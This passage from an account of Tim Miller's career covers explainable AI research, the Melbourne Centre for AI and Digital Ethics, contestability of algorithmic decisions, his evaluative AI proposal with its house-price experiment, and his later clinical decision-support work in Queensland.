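There is some evidence for the first guess too. Vered, Howe, Miller, Sonenberg and Velloso compared two ways of showing people how an intelligent agent reasons. One took them through the information in a fixed order, and the other let them ask for the parts they wanted. The team reported in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), the proceedings of a Melbourne workshop, that people who could choose performed equally well with less work and trusted the agent significantly more.

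Madumal and colleagues said the hand-drawn diagram was a weakness of their method, because somebody has to know the causes before the program can explain them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) later removed this requirement with a program that learns the causal structure on its own.

### A centre with the law school

Dana might understand why the bank refused her and still think the refusal unfair. Whether she can do anything about it depends on the law and the bank's procedures. Miller increasingly worked with lawyers, and in November 2019 he was preparing to open a new centre with Jeannie Paterson, a professor at Melbourne Law School. Knights reports in *The ethics of artificial intelligence* that Miller called it "alarmingly common" for algorithms to produce results biased by ethnic background, gender or sexuality. Miller thought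 suitable legal standards might already exist, but that the tools for applying them to AI were out of date.

The Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE) opened in March 2020 with Paterson and Miller as co-directors. The University of Melbourne's April announcement, *New centre to address AI and digital ethics*, lists the faculties of law, engineering, arts and science as its backers. Paterson specialised in contracts, consumer rights and consumer credit, and Miller in computer science. The announcement gives Miller's title as associate professor and CAIDE's *Annual Report 2020* gives it as professor, so he was promoted later in 2020 or very soon afterwards.

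Paterson and Miller divided the teaching by discipline. Paterson ran AI, Ethics and the Law, which 168 undergraduates from science, arts and biomedicine took in its first semester. Miller coordinated The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a subject for master's students in computing, which began in 2021 with 169 students. The centre also held a summer academy for 33 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers and five public events, including a pub lunch on fake news.

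In its first year, CAIDE made submissions to three federal inquiries, on a national AI action plan, the Privacy Act, and Australia's capabilities in AI and autonomous systems. Two of the centre's professional staff, Adam Lodders and Gabby Bush, led this work. The Attorney-General's discussion paper on the Privacy Act quoted a submission from the centre three times and cited it 37 times, according to CAIDE (2021).

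Miller and Paterson also wrote with the philosopher Simon Coghlan about the ethics of software that watches students during online exams, and with Bush about how transparency could help customers contest prices that differ from person to person.

Miller wrote for the general public mostly in *Pursuit*, the University of Melbourne's online magazine. In May 2020, Miller, Bush, Lodders and Paterson argued that people who used digital assistants were trading privacy for convenience, and suggested simple steps to limit what the devices do. In another piece, he warned that surveillance brought in against COVID-19 might outlast the pandemic. Elsewhere he accepted that organisations could justify some monitoring if they took transparency and fairness into account. In September 2020, he wrote with Bush and Henrietta Lyons about the British exam regulator's use of an algorithm to estimate the grades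 of students who could not sit their exams. They called for keeping humans and accountability in automated decision-making.

### Challenging a decision

Lyons was a doctoral student in computing and a tutor at CAIDE. She, Miller and Velloso studied contestability, the ability of a person affected by an algorithmic decision to challenge it and have it reviewed. In 2019 the Australian government had proposed eight voluntary principles for AI, including contestability, which apparently no such framework had included before. The government said there must be "an efficient process" for a challenge but did not specify the process.

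In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller studied how others understood contestability. They read the 116 public responses to the government's discussion paper and analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals or remedies. The respondents included Microsoft, Adobe, universities, public agencies and community groups. They agreed that contestability protects individuals, and mostly described the processes people use to challenge human decisions. They disagreed on whether it was a separate principle or part of fairness or accountability, and many doubted its value unless someone could enforce it.

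Lyons and colleagues distinguish contestability from what computer scientists call recourse, a list of things a person could change to get a different result. For Dana, recourse might be to pay off $4,000 of her card debt and apply again. This assumes that the refusal was correct. If the bank has confused her with somebody else, or if she thinks it shouldn't count a new job against anyone, she needs a person or body to hear her case. She also needs a different explanation. She could learn what to change from a contrast with Sam, but to find a mistake she would have to see the data the bank used about her.

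Companies may not want to reveal how their algorithms make decisions. In *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021), an article for *Pursuit*, Lyons and colleagues describe teachers in Houston who lost their jobs over scores from an algorithm. Its maker claimed the equations and source code as trade secrets, so the teachers could not find out how their scores were calculated. They successfully argued that this breached their right to due process. Many of the Australian submissions wanted a human to review each disputed decision, but Lyons and colleagues point out that there could be far too many to review. They favour involving the people affected while a system is being designed, which might leave fewer decisions to dispute.

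The submissions can't show what those people want, because most came from universities and companies. Lyons, Miller and Velloso later asked people directly in an online study, reported in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (2023). Earlier work had found that people generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one, and the three researchers suggest that people expect a human to be easier to influence. Participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives did have a stronger preference for human review. They valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence the outcome and make sure that the reviewer understood. This complicates the case for human review a little, because a reviewer whom Dana can win over may correct an injustice but may also favour applicants who argue well.

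### Lawyers and new technology

In 2021 the Menzies Foundation gave CAIDE a grant for a four-year project, the Ninian Stephen Law Program, to help the legal profession deal with new technology. Paterson and Miller led it with Lars Kulik and Atif Ahmad. Its main report, *New Legal Thinking for Emerging Technologies*, came out in March 2024, after Miller had left Melbourne. He wrote it with Ahmad and Fahimeh Abedi, the program's research fellow.

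They found that clients were asking for more advice on new technology and that lawyers were poorly equipped to give it. Lawyers lacked skills, worked in organisations not set up for the task, had an outdated view of their own role and seldom worked with technologists. They recommended continual training, closer collaboration with other professions and changes to what lawyers do, according to CAIDE's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). CAIDE responded with five policy forums that year, on subjects such as copyright, legal education and fraud.

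Miller was still co-director of the centre at the end of 2021, and presumably gave up the post when he moved to Queensland in 2023. Paterson stayed on as director. In 2024 Coghlan became the centre's first deputy director, and Marc Cheong, a data scientist who also works in philosophy, joined him as co-deputy. By the end of that year they had secured funding for another five years. Coghlan had also taken over The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which now had 400 students.

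## Queensland since 2023: decision support, medicine and a joint centre with India

A paper that Miller posted in March 2023 still gives a Melbourne address, so he probably moved back to the University of Queensland later that year. He is a professor in its School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, and Melbourne has kept him on as an honorary professor. On his own page, Miller says he wants to make expert decision makers more capable "by using artificial intelligence to do the hard things".

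He also holds the TIET-UQ Chair of Data Science. TIET, the Thapar Institute of Engineering and Technology in Patiala, Punjab, India, runs a Centre of Excellence in Data Science and AI jointly with the University of Queensland. The partners hope to make Punjab a hub for AI research, according to The Tribune's *Data science, AI centre comes up at Thapar institute*.

Miller directs the TIET-UQ Centre of Excellence in Data Science and AI with Inderveer Channa, a computer scientist at Thapar who works on cloud computing and machine learning. The centre works on healthcare, cybersecurity, agriculture, infrastructure and the behavioural sciences. It has 48 active projects, 156 undergraduate interns and 135 faculty researchers, 105 of them at Thapar.

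### Bluster and Prudence

By the time he moved, Miller had come to doubt much of explainable AI, including a kind of explanation he had recommended himself. His doubts were partly about trust. In 2021 he had worked with Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović and Yoav Goldberg on the difference between warranted and unwarranted trust. Trust in an AI system is warranted if it results from the system being trustworthy. A doctor's trust in a program is warranted if it comes from the program having been right about many similar patients, but not if it comes from the screen looking professional, even if the program happens to be good. This standard is stricter than the one Miller's group used in 2017, when they suggested simpler explanations as a way to establish trust.

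Unwarranted trust in an AI system leads people to follow its advice when it is wrong (over-reliance), and unwarranted distrust leads them to reject its advice when it is right (under-reliance). Researchers had hoped that explanations would reduce both. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argued that explanations had mostly failed to do this because people often don't engage with them. In one experiment he cites, people felt they understood a system better after reading explanations that contained no useful information. In a study of his own, expert board gamers mostly ignored an AI assistant's recommendations and explanations.

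Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. When Miller put the choice to an audience of over 100 people, three preferred Bluster. (They were choosing between descriptions, and people with a real decision to make at the end of a long day might like Bluster better.)

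Most decision-support tools resemble Bluster. Suppose a doctor examines a mark on a patient's back using a tool that displays a probable diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The tool also lists the features that support this diagnosis. If she agrees, she may stop looking. If she suspects melanoma, the tool can show her why melanoma is less likely, but it won't help her find evidence for melanoma.

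Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, gives a person evidence for and against the options they are considering instead of recommending one. In his mock-up, the tool starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights three that seem plausible. The doctor picks one to examine. The mark's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding count in favour of basal cell carcinoma, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then do the same for melanoma before making the diagnosis herself.

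He thinks this suits the way experts already work. Research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues suggests that experts use intuition to find a few likely answers and then look for evidence about each. Miller also cites Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller therefore disagrees with researchers who want tools to suppress intuition in favour of slow, deliberate reasoning.

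The argument also counts against contrastive explanation, which Miller's 2019 review had made central to explainable AI. In the 2023 paper he calls it persuasive, because it supports the machine's answer and refutes the others. The two positions are compatible, because a contrastive explanation can tell a person why a bank refused them a loan, while a doctor who hasn't yet made a decision needs something else.

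Miller thinks evaluative AI suits decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made in bulk. Evaluative AI also wouldn't help anyone judge how much each outcome matters to the people affected. In the mock-up, the tool narrows seven diagnoses to three, which is already a form of advice, and a doctor could over-rely on that shortlist just as she could on a single answer. Good evidence about the three won't help her much if the right diagnosis is among the other four.

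### Adding up the evidence

To test the idea, researchers needed a way to calculate evidence for and against each option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used weight of evidence, a measure from statistics. It compares how common a fact is when a hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false:

weight of evidence = log [ P(fact if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact if it is false) ]

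A positive number supports the hypothesis and a negative number counts against it. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a house belongs in the top third of prices. The house is fairly new but in a poor location. With invented percentages, and logarithms to base 2 to keep the numbers simple, the calculation looks like this:

| Fact | Share of high-priced houses | Share of other houses | Ratio | Weight for "high" |
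|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly new | 80% | 20% | 4 | +2 |
| Poor location | 10% | 20% | ½ | −1 |
| Total | | | 2 | +1 |

A total of +1 doubles the odds. Before we looked at the house, the odds that it was in the top third were 1 to 2, so now they are 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

Adding the weights is correct only if the facts are independent, which the classifier in the study also assumed. Facts about real houses are not independent. If newer houses also tend to be better built, the sum partly counts the same advantage twice. But people can overrule the method. If a tool treats thick hair around a skin lesion as strong evidence, a doctor who knows that hair is irrelevant can set its weight to zero.

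Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using house sales from Ames, Iowa. Each participant saw six facts about each of 12 houses and divided 100 points among a low, medium and high price according to how likely each seemed. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI's prediction was wrong for half of them, but didn't tell the participants. They randomly assigned each participant one of three kinds of help.

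| What participants saw | Brier score (lower is better) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices, with the prediction hidden | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score penalises misplaced confidence, and lower scores are better. Putting 70% on an answer scores 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. People who saw the evidence on all three prices did significantly better than the other two groups, although the effect was small. The task was hard for everyone. Putting 50% on a favourite every time would have scored 0.25, better than the average of all three groups.

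Where the prediction was hidden, over-reliance means choosing the same wrong answer as the AI, and under-reliance means choosing a different answer when the AI was right. People who saw the prediction agreed with about 4.4 of the six wrong predictions, compared with 3.2 for those who saw all the evidence. The second group also went against slightly more of the six correct predictions, 1.5 compared with 1.1. The group that saw evidence without knowing which price it was about did poorly, and many of them seem to have ignored the evidence and judged from the facts about the house.

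The trade-off looks good partly because the AI was wrong so often. If it had been right about 90 houses in 100 and people had behaved as they did in the experiment, seeing all the evidence would have saved them from about two wrong predictions but led them to reject about six more correct ones. The two designs would do equally well when the AI was right about 76% of the time, or somewhat less, since a person who avoids the AI's mistake can still make a different one. People might behave differently with a more accurate tool, but on these figures evaluative AI is most useful for difficult cases, in which the AI is often wrong, or for cases where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

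In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices. On ten of the 12 houses, those who had the evidence for every price mentioned evidence more often than the other groups did. They also noticed when two prices were about equally well supported, which a single recommendation would have hidden. For one house, though, all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. Everyone chose medium, but the correct answer was high. People can therefore still over-rely on bad evidence when using evaluative AI, even though it protects them from a bad recommendation.

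The participants were also laypeople, and experts may behave differently. Le and colleagues cite earlier studies in which radiologists who first formed their own view made less use of AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate. Doctors are the people Miller most wants to help, so this finding is awkward for a method that starts from the doctor's own hypothesis.

### The extra effort

Miller himself raised the most obvious objection to evaluative AI, that it requires people to think more, which they don't always want to do. In earlier experiments, making people engage with a decision before they saw the AI's answer had slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked these designs least. People who ignore explanations might also ignore evidence, but Miller argues that evaluative AI would give them more control and let them follow a process that comes naturally to them.

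The house-price experiment is mildly encouraging here, because all three groups took about 18 minutes. But the participants were paid volunteers with a bonus for getting at least nine answers right, and no one was waiting for them to finish. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study that adopts evaluative AI, grants that decision makers may prefer simple recommendations. It holds that the effort can be worthwhile when the stakes are high and there is time, but it cites Miller as the source for this claim. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice* (2026), a review of recent experiments, similarly found that engagement matters for reliance on AI advice but "comes at a cost".

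Other researchers have found that explanations can help without replacing the recommendation. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, compared written explanations with ones that highlighted the relevant information. People over-relied on the AI less when they got the highlights, which were easier to take in. If checking the AI's answer is easy enough, perhaps people will do it, and a designer could keep the recommendation. This is probably the best argument against abandoning recommendation-based explanation, even in only some situations. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting.

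Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026), a different group, have developed an idea close to Miller's. *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* presents a prototype that helps people combine pieces of evidence and adjust their opinions to match. Their theoretical framework also implies that making an AI more accurate may worsen over-reliance. This seems plausible, since someone who has seen a tool succeed fifty times in a row has little reason to check it the next time.

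### Fluent explanations and debating machines

Language models can now produce a well-written explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Miller has studied this problem at Queensland with Bing Tuo and Gianluca Demartini, who co-supervises doctoral research into online safety with him. The University of Queensland lists "Easy to read, easy to trust", a paper that the three presented at a conference in Virginia in September 2026, on people who decide whether posts are hate speech. The paper attributes over-reliance in this task to processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information.

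Earlier research had similar findings. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, people rated the model's explanations as fluent and logically sound, but their persuasiveness could lead people to misjudge whether a post was hateful. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) reports that readers could not reliably tell fluent falsehoods from the truth without a signal of where a text came from. The falsehoods scored slightly higher on average, at 6.28 against 5.78, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In *Explaining Too Much?*, summaries of a model's reasoning raised people's trust in the model but did not improve their performance.

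An explanation can be easy to read without being easy to check, which may account for the apparent contradiction with Vasconcelos, whose easier explanations reduced over-reliance. A highlight shows a moderator which words in a post matter, so she can check them herself. A smooth paragraph about why the post is hateful may convince her without giving her anything to check. If this is right, designers should worry less about how readable an explanation is than about how quickly a person could use it to find a mistake.

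Tuo, Miller and Demartini also wrote a 2026 journal article with Brydon Wang that proposes debate between several AI agents to counter over-reliance in legal decisions. As in evaluative AI, the person hears a case for more than one answer and makes the final decision. But the agents choose the arguments, whereas evaluative AI lets the person choose what to examine.

An experiment on claims about COVID-19 shows why debate might help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debates with "consultancy", in which people talked to a single AI adviser. Among people with mainstream views on the disease, 22.9% of judgements went from right to wrong after consultancy, compared with 8.6% after debate. They began and ended with the right answer in 55.6% of the debates and 40.5% of the consultancies. Legal questions may be harder to test this way, because lawyers can disagree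 about a case without either making a mistake.

### Hospitals

Much of Miller's recent work is about medicine, and he often collaborates on it with Ian Scott, a Brisbane physician. In 2024, they and Carmel Crock asked in the *Medical Journal of Australia* whether conversational AI was ready to improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In 2025, Scott, Miller and three others reviewed the use of generative AI in clinical practice for the same journal and proposed an agenda for introducing it. These articles are reviews and commentary, and don't show whether such tools benefit patients.

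In 2026 Daisuke Yukita, Scott and Miller published a study of what clinicians think about discharge summaries written by AI. A discharge summary tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital, so the doctor who signs it has to notice anything the program left out or made up. Doctors can over-rely on the program by trusting text that looks finished, even though there is no recommendation to accept or reject. Miller also contributed to a comparison of language models that extract structured information from nurses' handover conversations. The transcripts were synthetic, which protects patients' privacy but may make the task easier than it would be on a noisy ward.

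His doctoral students are working on related problems. One project, which Miller supervises with Scott and Maxime Cordeil, is about how to present AI predictions to clinicians. Another is about explainable decision support for detecting skin cancer. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) had already turned the skin-lesion example into a public tool that shows evidence for and against different diagnoses of an image. A third is about how people can verify what language models write.

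In 2025 Miller advertised for a researcher to join a new laboratory at the University of Queensland. The university described the job as designing decision-support systems for clinical settings and testing them in experiments and field studies, with the aim of balancing human control with AI that works at scale. That balance is particularly difficult for evaluative AI, because a doctor may have time to examine three diagnoses for one worrying lesion but not for every patient in a crowded clinic.

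### Speaking to the public

Since 2023, Miller's public talks have mostly been on practical topics. The University of Queensland announced him as a panellist for an April 2025 webinar on the advantages and risks of AI in everyday life. He does not appear to have taken a public position in this period on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments should regulate AI.

In *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, Miller explained to schoolteachers that language models infer missing words, and that AI "is not magic" but can still be helpful. He showed ChatGPT's answers to a sum about somebody who has 419 red apples and 201 green ones and eats 300. When asked how many red apples were left, ChatGPT subtracted all 300 from the red ones. When asked about the green ones, it subtracted all 300 from those and got minus 99. A teacher who saw only the first answer could easily have accepted it, though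 the current leading models are unlikely to make this mistake.

Miller also encouraged the teachers to use language models as "tools for thought". In his demonstration, a user who wants to design an experiment tells the model not to give the answer, but to ask questions, comment on the user's replies and point out anything important that is missing. Anyone with a chatbot can therefore try something like Prudence without waiting for researchers to build it, although they have to remember to ask the chatbot to work this way.
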